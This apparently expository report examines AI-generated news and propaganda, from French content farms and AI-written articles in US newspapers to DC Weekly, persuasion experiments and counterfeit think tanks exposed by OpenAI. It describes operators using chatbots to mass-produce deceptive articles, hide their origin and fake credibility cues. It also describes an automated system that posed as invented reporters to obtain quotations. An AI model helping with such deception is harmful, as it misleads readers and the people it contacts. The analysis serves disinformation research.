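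The other way is to get articles into Google Discover, a feed that recommends stories to people who haven't searched for anything, and earn advertising money from visitors. By Manach's count, AI-generated sites made up almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most in the summer of 2025. In April 2026, about 23 million people in France visited the most recommended of these sites. Manach thinks people spent longer on deceptive articles because they were examining them and writing complaints, and that Google's software treated the extra time as a sign that they liked the articles.

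Operators get much of their material from real newspapers. More than 40 French news organisations took legal action against one site that copied about 6,000 articles a day. TorrentFreak's *AI-Powered News Piracy Site Blocked By ISPs After Court Sides With Publishers* reports that Manach used the site as an example while teaching journalists about fact-checking. One of his students found that the site had copied their new article within half an hour of publication.

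### Ordinary newspapers

Some companies buy existing news sites, which may keep the names that readers trusted when people wrote the articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites...* that Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing across its network after an investigation by the technology site Futurism.

Many newspapers have adopted AI without changing hands. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), researchers ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It flagged about 9% of the articles, labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others machine-written.

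The team included Pangram's chief executive, so it had an interest in showing that the detector was useful. But Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, so false positives probably account for little of the 9%.

AI use varied widely among newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. A minority of small newspapers with very high rates created much of this gap. The median small newspaper had 2.9% of its articles flagged, compared with 1.8% at the median large one.

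Differences between owners were even larger. Pangram flagged over 15% of articles for AI use at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, compared with under 1% at Hearst. By topic, the share was highest for weather, at 27.7%, followed by science and technology at 16.1% and health at 11.7%. It was around 5% for crime and religion. Advance Publications, which disclosed that it used AI for weather reports, did so for 81% of its weather articles. A routine forecast written from reliable data may be accurate, so the overall 9% figure does not measure how many articles are low quality.

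The detector, Pangram, flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, for AI use, compared with 8% of English articles. To test whether machine translation could explain the difference, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Pangram's scores fell on average, which suggests that machine translation by itself does not explain it.

One of the newspapers in the sample, the *Argonaut*, was entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters. It looked more like a content farm than a local newspaper that uses a chatbot to edit its prose, but the 9% figure includes articles from both.

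### Opinion pages and disclosure

Opinion pages at three of the most prestigious newspapers contained much more AI text than their news pages. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, 6.4 times the rate for their other articles (0.7%). The opinion rate was still only half the rate for American newspapers as a whole. The gap between opinion and other articles ranged from less than twofold at *The New York Times* to tenfold at *The Washington Post*.

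Guest writers, including politicians, executives and scientists, wrote most of the opinion articles flagged for AI use, while regular columnists hardly used AI. Most of the flagged articles mixed human and AI writing, so a senator or an assistant may have written a draft and had a model improve it. A newspaper can set rules for its own reporters more easily than it can find out how a guest produced an article.

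Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI to write articles. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles that the detector Pangram had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. They found no public policy on AI at 186 of the newspapers. Two others banned AI-written content, yet each had published one of the flagged articles.

AI text can also get into an article without the reporter's knowledge. Among articles that Pangram labelled human-written and that contained long quotations, 3.4% had at least one quotation that looked AI-generated. In one case, a press office probably supplied a machine-written quotation about planting trees at schools.

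### Do machine-written articles contain more errors?

The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found errors in 41 of the AI-generated articles and five of the human-written ones, and concluded that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain "hallucinated" claims, a term that usually refers to things a model has made up.

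Some of the errors were serious. One article quoted people at a public meeting, but most of the quotations were not in the transcript. Other errors were almost comic. A newspaper's history of itself said it printed five days a week when it printed two.

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the human group had only five errors. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3 to 20.

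The two groups may also have differed in other ways, which is the bigger problem. AI-generated articles were more common at certain small newspapers and on certain topics. If those newspapers have fewer editors, their articles might contain more errors whether or not a machine writes them. Russell and colleagues do not describe matching the articles by newspaper, topic or length, or hiding the labels from the people who checked the articles. Someone who knows that a machine wrote an article may look harder for mistakes.

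They also counted factual errors as hallucinations without establishing that a model had caused them. According to one article, 52% of adult women in the US were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the real figure was 19%. The sentence reads like part of a speech, so the mistake may have been the speaker's. The same article called Donald Trump the "former president" in 2025, which looks more like the mistake of a model relying on old training data.

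The comparison is good evidence that newspapers publish many AI-generated articles without adequate checking. It is much weaker evidence that AI makes a newspaper eight times as inaccurate, and it does not cover mixed articles. A fairer test would pair AI-generated and human-written articles from the same newspaper on the same topic, and not tell fact-checkers which were which.

Even if the error rates are right, human-written articles would account for most of the inaccurate ones. Of every 1,000 newspaper articles, about 45 of the 909 written by people would contain an error, compared with 21 of the 52 generated by AI. This would change if newspapers used AI for a much larger share of their articles without checking them more carefully.

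### Propaganda sites

NewsGuard has linked 358 of the 3,006 sites on its March 2026 list, or about 12%, to the Russian network CopyCop. CopyCop's operators don't need their filler articles to earn money, so breaking even matters less to them.

Propagandists can also use what other sites publish. An AI content farm called CitizenWatchReport falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and it then spread to large social media accounts in the US. The claim was useful to Russia whether the site published it for political reasons, for money or by mistake.

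### False claims that nobody intended

A model can introduce a false claim while doing what a publisher asked. It may invent a quotation while rewriting a news story, replace a current fact with an outdated one, or present a joke as news. NewsGuard found that an AI-generated site had started a viral hoax by rewriting a satirical article about the suicide of a supposed psychiatrist to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. This may not have been an accident, since O'Connor describes an Iranian-backed site spreading the claim as part of a campaign against Netanyahu.

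Manach told Jordaan about a search specialist who was publishing thousands of articles a day, some of which falsely accused French hypermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat or washing rotten food with bleach. Manach says the AI model had made these stories up. They may have spread because an alarming false story attracts more clicks than an accurate but unremarkable one. A recommendation system that favours whatever people click on can select false stories even though nobody prefers them to true ones. Manach has also seen human journalists repeat made-up claims from AI-generated sites.

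An operator who publishes thousands of articles a day without reading them bears some blame for the false ones, because anyone doing this can expect some to be wrong. But the operator is being careless for profit, whereas the people in most of the 2023 threat models wanted to deceive. Goldstein and colleagues assumed in their cost calculation that a person would review each machine-written post and discard the unusable ones. A propagandist needs that review because a post with the wrong message is useless, but a content farm can skip it because a false article can earn as much as a true one.

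Safeguards designed for malicious users also miss much of this material. In April 2023 the website CelebritiesDeaths.com published a report of President Biden's death that broke off with a chatbot's refusal to fabricate such news. The request was detectably harmful because the story was false. A request to rewrite a real news story in 500 words looks harmless, and nothing in it shows whether the model will get the facts wrong.

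## Does machine-written propaganda reach people and change their minds?

In experiments, people find machine-written propaganda about as convincing as propaganda written by people. Most of the real operations that investigators have exposed reached small audiences. Those that reached larger audiences did so mainly because news outlets or popular accounts repeated their material. Nobody has measured how many minds they changed.

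The effect of a campaign depends on how much its operators publish, how many people see it, and how many of those people believe it. As a rough calculation:

people persuaded = articles published × readers per article × share of readers persuaded

Suppose a site publishes 1,000 articles, each with 50 readers of its own, and persuades 2% of those 50,000 readers, or 1,000 people. If a language model lets the site publish 2,400 articles and each still gets 50 readers of its own, the total rises to 2,400. If the extra articles only compete for the same 50,000 readers, the total stays at 1,000. The 2023 argument that fears about AI misinformation were overblown assumes something close to the second outcome.

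### DC Weekly before and after GPT-3

The most detailed evidence on how AI changes a real campaign comes from the Russian propaganda site DC Weekly. Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of its posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023.

According to the researchers, the site stopped copying stories and began rewording them with AI on 20 September 2023. One of the first reworded articles carried a notice saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

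The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the 22,889 articles from April to November also suggest that its range of subjects widened. To measure this, the researchers used software that sorts the vocabulary of a collection into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated every article's entropy, which is higher when an article spreads more evenly across topics:

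entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*₂₈ log *p*₂₈)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the article that belongs to the first topic, *p*₂ the share that belongs to the second, and so on. An article entirely about one topic scores zero. The average score rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. It also rose when the researchers used other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48.

This is an odd way to measure a site's range, because it averages how mixed the topics are within each article. A site with a thousand articles, each on a single different subject, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence. DC Weekly had depended on a few highly partisan sites, but after the switch it drew mainly on Fox News and various Russian state outlets.

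The site also published more about guns and crime. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned guns, and the average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could explain part of the rise, but a sizeable increase remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

A before-and-after comparison of one site can't separate the effect of the model from everything else that changed. Fox News may publish more crime stories than the sites DC Weekly had copied before. The operators may have hired people or received more money that September. A better test would compare DC Weekly with a similar site that kept copying stories by hand during the same months, but DC Weekly was the only outlet in the operation that claimed to be in the United States.

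### Did the articles become less convincing?

Wack and colleagues surveyed American adults to test whether the extra output had made the site less persuasive. They randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and showed each participant articles from only one period. The sample was balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. Of 892 participants, they excluded eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, which left 880.

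Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5, and the credibility of the website on a similar scale. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their claims. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants rated the site almost equally credible in the two periods, with a gap of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (*p* = 0.513). They were no less willing to share the AI-assisted articles than the older ones.

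The survey is reasonable evidence that using AI did not make the articles much less persuasive. But it covered only 20 articles on one subject, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the two sets. The comparison was also with text that DC Weekly had taken from other outlets, so it doesn't show how well GPT-3 would do against a skilled propagandist writing from scratch.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

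An earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), came closer to that comparison. It started with six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and another that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians.

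For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show it the style. They had it write three articles per topic, 18 in all, and discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long.

In December 2021, researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person rated the main claims on four of six topics without reading anything about them, then read an article on each of the other two and rated those claims. The unread topics served as the control.

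| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with its main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| Edited prompt, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

Without selection, GPT-3's articles were 3.9 percentage points less persuasive than the original propaganda. Most did about as well as the originals, but a few poor ones lowered the average. Having a person read the output and remove the two articles that never made the intended claim closed most of the gap. Having a fluent English speaker clean up the prompt did too, partly because the original propaganda contained typing and grammatical errors that GPT-3 might otherwise imitate. In both cases, the remaining difference was too small to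 distinguish from chance.

The 52.7% in the last row needs more caution because it uses the article that performed best with the survey's own participants on each topic. Some of those articles will have come out ahead by luck, so their advantage would probably shrink with new readers. A propagandist would also have to test the articles on an audience to find the best ones, although that would be cheap.

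The original articles were not a high standard to match, since only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy and 52.4% thought they were well written. The large effects may also reflect the topics. Few Americans can have had firm opinions about medical shortages in Syria, so a single article could provide most of what they knew. Goldstein and colleagues recommended testing issues that people know and care more about, where effects would probably be smaller.

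Larger experiments with newer models have mostly studied conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extra training made a small open-weight Llama model at least as persuasive as a version of the closed GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need a closed model to reach that level of persuasiveness. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reported that conversations with AI affected both opinions and behaviour, such as signing petitions.

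Another experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders. But its researchers pointed out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer. Reaching more people may therefore matter more for mass persuasion than making a better argument.

### What people find in search results

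The AI share of new articles is a poor guide to what people read. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the marketing agency Graphite examined Google's results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. It ran the English articles and lists from the first two pages of results through the AI detector Surfer in 500-word blocks. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of it to AI.

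By that measure, AI had generated 14% of the articles and people had written the rest. Among articles ranked first, the AI share was 7%. Graphite also compared pairs of pages, one human-written and one AI-generated, that appeared for the same search term. The human-written page ranked higher on average, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance.

Graphite turned a sample of the search terms into questions for two chatbots that search the web, ChatGPT and Perplexity. Of the articles each chatbot cited, 82% were human-written and 18% were AI-generated.

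Surfer wrongly flags 4.2% of human articles as AI-written and misses 0.6% of AI articles, at least among those Graphite made with GPT-4o. Correcting for these errors reduces the AI share of Google's results from 14% to about 10%, and the share in first place from 7% to about 3%. The correction strengthens Graphite's conclusion that AI articles were rare at the top of the results.

The reason they were rare is less clear. Roughly half of new English articles were machine-written by then, but search results include many pages older than ChatGPT, so they would contain much less AI text than a sample of new articles even if Google treated AI and human text alike. Older pages have also had more time to collect links, which could explain why human pages ranked higher in the paired comparison. Visokay and colleagues likewise found less AI text on widely linked sites. Graphite acknowledges that it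 is hard to isolate the effect of any one factor on ranking.

Graphite also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells companies help with attracting visitors, and a finding that cheap, unedited AI articles fail gives those companies a reason to pay for something better. Graphite suggests that AI drafts with heavy human editing may work well, but did not test this. It does describe its method in detail and invites others to share conflicting data.

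The study counted results, not clicks. It covered everyday subjects such as food, travel and cryptocurrency, so it doesn't show what people find when they look up a political rumour. It also excludes feeds such as Google Discover, through which AI-generated sites have reached large audiences in France.

### The same text, with 57 views or 150,000

When propaganda spreads on social media, the account that posts it can matter much more than the wording. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user with links to the Russian network Rybar had generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each from a different account, and their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

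The account that posted the most-viewed tweet had more than 600,000 followers, and the one that posted the least-viewed had 827. Six tweets are not a proper experiment, and an operator might save the best text for the biggest account. But it is hard to attribute a 2,600-fold difference in views to the writing when the texts came from one prompt.

Propaganda posted from accounts with few followers can reach very few people, even when a lot of work goes into it. A Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, produced cartoons, videos and posts on several platforms. OpenAI's investigators found videos with single-digit views and tweets that mostly had no likes or replies. The most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The investigators had probably missed some of the campaign, since the campaign's own report said that platforms had removed almost 200 of its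 accounts within days.

Ben Nimmo of OpenAI argued in a 2024 interview published by KQED that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better. But he said it does not solve their main problem, which is getting the material in front of people in a way that seems credible.

### The Breakout Scale

In 2020, before he worked for OpenAI, Nimmo devised the most widely used measure of an operation's reach. *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, sorts operations into six categories by how far their material travels. OpenAI has applied the scale to many of the operations it has exposed.

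| Category | How far the material travels | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Chinese campaign about technology and tariffs (June 2026) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The highest rating for any of the five operations in the May 2024 report |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar's posts, at the top end (February 2026); the supposed expert institute, at the lower end (August 2026) |
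| 4 | Mainstream media repeat it | Campaigns in Argentina and Africa, at the low end (February 2026); Iran's fake journalists (October 2026) |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it | Russia's fake research centre in Latin America (October 2026) |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these operations |

An analyst can apply the scale quickly using public evidence, without knowing what the operators wanted. As Brookings explains, it does not require measuring changes in the target audience's behaviour, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

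A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience either. The Argentine campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom prosecutors accused of leading a cult. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts received fewer than ten reactions each. It reached Category 4 because some regional news sites published its articles. Rybar's main Telegram channel alone had about 1.4 million subscribers, but Rybar stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat the material.

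The October 2026 ratings were the highest so far. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, Johnson (2026) described the rated campaigns as the first high-impact ones that OpenAI had reported, although two operations had already narrowly reached Category 4 that February.

During protests in May 2026, the Russian operators spread a fake recording in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, which shows that the claim had become prominent enough to worry officials, though people may have heard it without believing it.

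The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that many of the articles drew few comments or reactions, although one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators' batches of social media comments attracted little attention. NPR reports that, across the two operations, OpenAI saw campaigns that placed stories in established media reach more people than campaigns that used fake accounts.

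Neither operation succeeded because of the volume of its machine-written text. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for recordings and to forge leaked documents, but local employees did much of the research centre's work. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, except that some of the work was easier. AI's marginal risk comes from the labour it saves, which the Breakout Scale can't measure.

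The rise in OpenAI's ratings, from 2 at most in May 2024 to 5 in October 2026, isn't good evidence that AI propaganda is becoming more successful. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and its investigators may have become better at finding elaborate operations. It is also rating the harm from misuse of its own product, which gives it a reason to prefer low scores.

### The 2024 elections

More than 50 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. That January, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years.

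Assessments from later that year were much less alarming. In May, OpenAI reported that none of the five operations it had exposed had gained a substantial audience through its models. One of them, run by a company in Israel, had partly targeted elections in India. In December, Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

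Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections, collected by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Similarly, Indian creators told Daepp and colleagues that they often made their use of AI obvious.

These assessments are good evidence against the prediction that convincing fake videos would overwhelm voters, but weaker evidence about text. A fact-checker can often recognise a fabricated video as AI-made, but seldom knows whether a person or a model wrote a false post, so Meta's figure could easily omit machine-written text. Meta also had an interest in reporting that it had managed the problem on its platforms.

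None of the assessments measured whether propaganda changed votes, which would be very hard to do. Even a poll of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point. A campaign that shifted the vote by a tenth of a point would be undetectable in such a poll but could still decide a very close election.

### What low averages can hide

Someone who still worries about AI propaganda can accept that these audiences were small and argue that researchers shouldn't focus on the typical post. Online audiences are very unequal. If 999 stories reach 100 people each and one reaches 5 million, that one story has nearly all the influence, and a sample of average size would probably miss it.

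Most of DC Weekly's articles were filler, but members of Congress repeated its invented story about President Zelenskyy's yachts. By Nimmo's definitions, that would put the operation in at least Category 5.

If success is partly luck, more attempts should produce more successes. Suppose each story has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching a large audience. A site that publishes 1,000 stories has a 63% chance that at least one will do so, and a site that publishes 2,400 has a 91% chance. This is a serious argument that cheap text will matter even though most of it fails.

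The argument that language models give propagandists more chances to succeed is weaker for DC Weekly, because the extra articles were mostly rewritten news. The operators invented little more than a dozen stories and promoted them through a wider network of outlets and social media accounts. A language model would have given them many more chances only if they could also have promoted many more stories.

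Harm could also build up slowly. Most experiments test one article or one conversation, whereas a real campaign can repeat a claim for years. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If 40% of the effect survived each month and every new conversation were as persuasive as the first, the total effect would level off at about 1.7 times that of a single conversation for someone who had one a month, and at about five times for someone who had one a week.

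Those assumptions are generous, since people probably respond less to an argument they have heard before. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that effects faded substantially within months, and it lists repeated conversations as a question for future work. Effects could plausibly accumulate slowly, but nobody has demonstrated this for propaganda.

Operators can also build up a source before using it. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that the supposed expert institute's small audience mattered less than what its operators had built, including a website full of respectable research and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty". The operators could have expanded the institute later, and a rating of its reach in its second year would not capture that potential.

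Measures of reach also have gaps. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the Breakout Scale for assuming that operators want wide exposure. The paper cites an operation that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, in which a company used Claude to run fake social media personas for paying clients. Anthropic said such operations needed measures that cover relationships and community membership. A persona that spends a year becoming a trusted member of a small group would stay in Category 1 of the scale, even if it persuaded everyone in the group.

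Even better counts of views would not show whether people believed what they saw. SKEMA Publika's *Maps without destinations?* (2026), a report from a French business school's think tank, argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. Social media companies are best placed to try to measure this, because they can tell which users saw an operation's posts before its removal. They could compare what those users later shared or followed with what similar users who missed the posts did. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who see propaganda often already follow accounts that agree with it.

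## How does cheap synthetic text change the ways a source can be faked?

Most campaigns that reached large audiences did so because a news outlet or a popular account repeated their material. Operators therefore have a reason to fake the source of a claim as well as the crowd that spreads it, since a journalist is more likely to quote a research institute than an account with 40 followers.

Cheap synthetic text helps operators fake the outward signs of a reliable source, such as a full archive and good prose in several languages. It helps much less with claims readers can check elsewhere, such as whether the people named on a website have heard of it. In the most elaborate fakes that OpenAI exposed in 2026, much of the impressive material was either stolen or produced in good faith by people who did not know who they were working for.

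### Two threat models

The warnings of 2023 were mostly about operators spreading false claims through many fake accounts. An operator can also fake the source itself, which requires a different threat model.

| | Many fake accounts | A counterfeit source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A state agency or firm for hire that runs accounts in bulk | A state agency or contractor that can wait months for results |
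| Goal | Make a claim look popular, or get people talking about it | Make a claim look like the work of an independent expert or reporter, so that others repeat it |
| Means | Invented ordinary people, automated logins and short posts in varied wording | A website with an archive and a list of experts, or an invented reporter who writes for real outlets |
| Cost | Text is almost free, but accounts with real followers are not | Text is almost free, but salaries, contacts and time are not |
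| Weak point | Few real people follow the accounts, and a platform can remove the whole network | The people and organisations it names can deny any connection |

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a typical case of the fake-account method, in which a Chinese group posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. Another Chinese campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found no popular, genuine account repeating the claim, and most of the campaign's posts got little or no response. Large networks can fail too, since X has taken down one with 200,000 accounts.

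A false claim can succeed without convincing anyone. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed two Clemson University researchers whose team had traced invented stories about President Zelenskyy from social media to Google searches. The stories came from the Russian campaign Storm-1516, which Recorded Future calls CopyCop. According to the interview, Russian operations now seldom try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. The two methods in the table can therefore work together. Fake accounts can make people curious about a claim, and those who look it up can then find a counterfeit source.

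Fake sources existed before language models. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet for years with articles it had copied by hand. This section examines which parts of the deception have become easier.

### Which signs of credibility have become cheap?

Most readers cannot check a news report for themselves, so they judge its source by credibility cues, the visible features that suggest reliability. A cue is informative only if genuine sources show it more often than fakes do. Many cues once met this condition simply because they took skilled work to produce.

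Good prose is the most obvious thing that cheap synthetic text makes easier to fake. The national security specialist Jessica Brandt points out that clumsy English once exposed foreign campaigns. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, she adds that operators now often use AI to create personas, profile photographs and videos of people talking to the camera. A page of staff profiles is therefore weak evidence that the staff exist.

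A deep archive of articles is just as cheap to generate. Williams and colleagues estimated that Gemini costs a tenth of a cent per article. At that price, 5,000 articles would cost $5, and versions in ten languages would cost about $50. Operators could always copy an existing archive for free, but a reworded one is much harder to trace to its source.

Some cues remain hard to fake because they depend on people the operator doesn't control. An operator can put a false date on an article but can't easily add the article to an independent archive's old copies of the site. Other outlets' past references to a source are also hard to invent. But someone can acquire a real record by buying a struggling newspaper, so a long history is better evidence about the newspaper than about its present owner.

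Links also vary in how easy they are to fake. Anyone can buy links from the networks of AI-written sites that search specialists run, but a university normally links to a source only if someone there thinks it is worth recommending.

Named people are a good sign if a reader can reach them through a channel the site does not control, such as a university's switchboard, but an exchange of emails is no longer enough. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* (a super PAC is an American political spending group) describes The Wire by Acutus, whose automated system drafted and reviewed articles and sent real people requests for quotations under invented reporters' names. One recipient became suspicious because the questions were loaded and the "reporter" offered only a written interview. A detector labelled 69% of the site's 94 articles entirely machine-generated.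 If the requests had worked, the site would have gained quotations from real people, which readers reasonably take as a sign of reporting.

### What is a cue worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a cue loses when fakes can copy it. In terms of odds:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of genuine outlets with the cue ÷ share of fakes with the cue)

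The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader finds an unfamiliar news site and thinks it equally likely to be genuine or fake (odds of 1 to 1). The site is well written, as are 90% of genuine outlets.

If 5% of fakes are well written, the odds that the site is genuine become 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 to 1, which is a probability of 18 ÷ 19, or about 95%. If 60% of fakes are well written, the odds become 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 to 1, and the probability is only 60%.

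| Share of fakes that are well written | Chance that a well-written site is genuine | Chance that a badly written site is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |

The last column shows that readers can still treat bad writing as a good reason to suspect a fake, but no longer have much reason to trust a source just because it is well written.

Several easily faked cues together may be worth no more than one. If good prose, a deep archive, several languages and staff profiles were independent, and each multiplied the odds by 1.5, all four would raise the chance from 50% to 84%. But an operator who uses a model to write articles can also use it to write translations and biographies. If every site that has one of the four cues has all of them, seeing all four raises the chance only to 60%, the same as seeing one.

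A cue that is hard to fake is more informative. Suppose a reader can reach a named editor through an independent channel at 50% of genuine outlets and 2% of fakes. Reaching the editor raises the chance that the outlet is genuine from 50% to 96%. Failing to reach the editor lowers it only to 34%, because half of genuine outlets would also fail this test.

### Why three websites can be one witness

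People also judge a claim by how many sources report it. Suppose each outlet of a certain kind would publish a story 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. One report triples the odds that the story is true, so a claim that started at even odds now has a 75% chance of being true. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the chance to 96%.

If one operator runs all three sites and publishes the same stories on each, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the chance that the story is true stays at 75%. The chance would be lower if the operator were a propagandist who would publish the story whether or not it was true, because then none of the reports would be evidence for it.

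Even a suspicion of common ownership should greatly reduce confidence in the claim. If there is a 50% chance that one operator runs all three sites, the chance that the claim is true is about 80%, much closer to the figure for one witness than for three. Three independent outlets would all publish a false story less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but a single operator would publish it on all three sites 20% of the time. Common ownership is therefore the most likely way for a false story to appear on all three.

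Genuine newspapers create a milder version of the problem when they all print the same news agency report, but they usually name the agency. Networks such as CopyCop hide the connection between their sites, and so do the search specialists who each run many AI-written sites.

A language model can turn one article into three that look like separate reporting, for a fraction of a cent. Before, when an operator pasted the same article into three sites, any reader who compared them could see their common origin.

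### The International Burke Institute

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a supposed expert institute that called itself the International Burke Institute and gave a street address in Israel. The ChatGPT users who promoted it were very likely in Russia. The institute's domain dated from February 2025, and by July 2026 its site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts. None of them had heard of the institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, also reports that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed a connection to them.

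OpenAI examined 36 articles, dated September 2025 to May 2026, that the Burke Institute's site linked to its experts, and found that 34 were copies. An emeritus professor at Bradford University wrote one of them, about the economic corridor between China and Pakistan, but the site credited a professor at Nottingham. Another came from the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, but the site attributed it to Kate Howell, who is really a professor of food chemistry in Australia. The article's authors include Kate Hooper, so the operators may have confused the two names.

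The stolen scholarship made the site look respectable, while its country reports and its "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia, carried its political message. One report compared France to a safe that somebody had opened and was selling off in parts. An index is useful to fake because a journalist can cite a country's rank in half a sentence and few readers will ask how it was calculated.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also used it to write replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute, and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Western countries and Türkiye. Those channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, more than the institute's own accounts.

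They told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian speakers, but they were less careful with their other material. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the nickname of Germany's former three-party government, so somebody had probably written the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it. A Telegram channel that posed as American promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Brandt's point about language mistakes disappearing applies to the social media posts but evidently not to the whole operation.

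The operators also tried to produce one of the cues that are harder to fake. Brandt reports that Meta, which removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram, found attempts to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic websites. A reader who looked for the institute's work elsewhere might then have found some.

The institute rejects the allegations. The Jerusalem Post quotes its objection to a Le Monde article that called it a "real-fake Israeli think tank". But its statement was unsigned, according to Brandt, and did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners. The institute names no founder or leader. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it, but could not establish what connection they had with the users in Russia.

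### The Social Research Center

Checking whether the staff existed would have exposed the Burke Institute, but not the Social Research Center, where real researchers worked. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The Russian operators had invented the researchers' manager, Mia Clark, and OpenAI named the case Operation "Dark Clark" after her.

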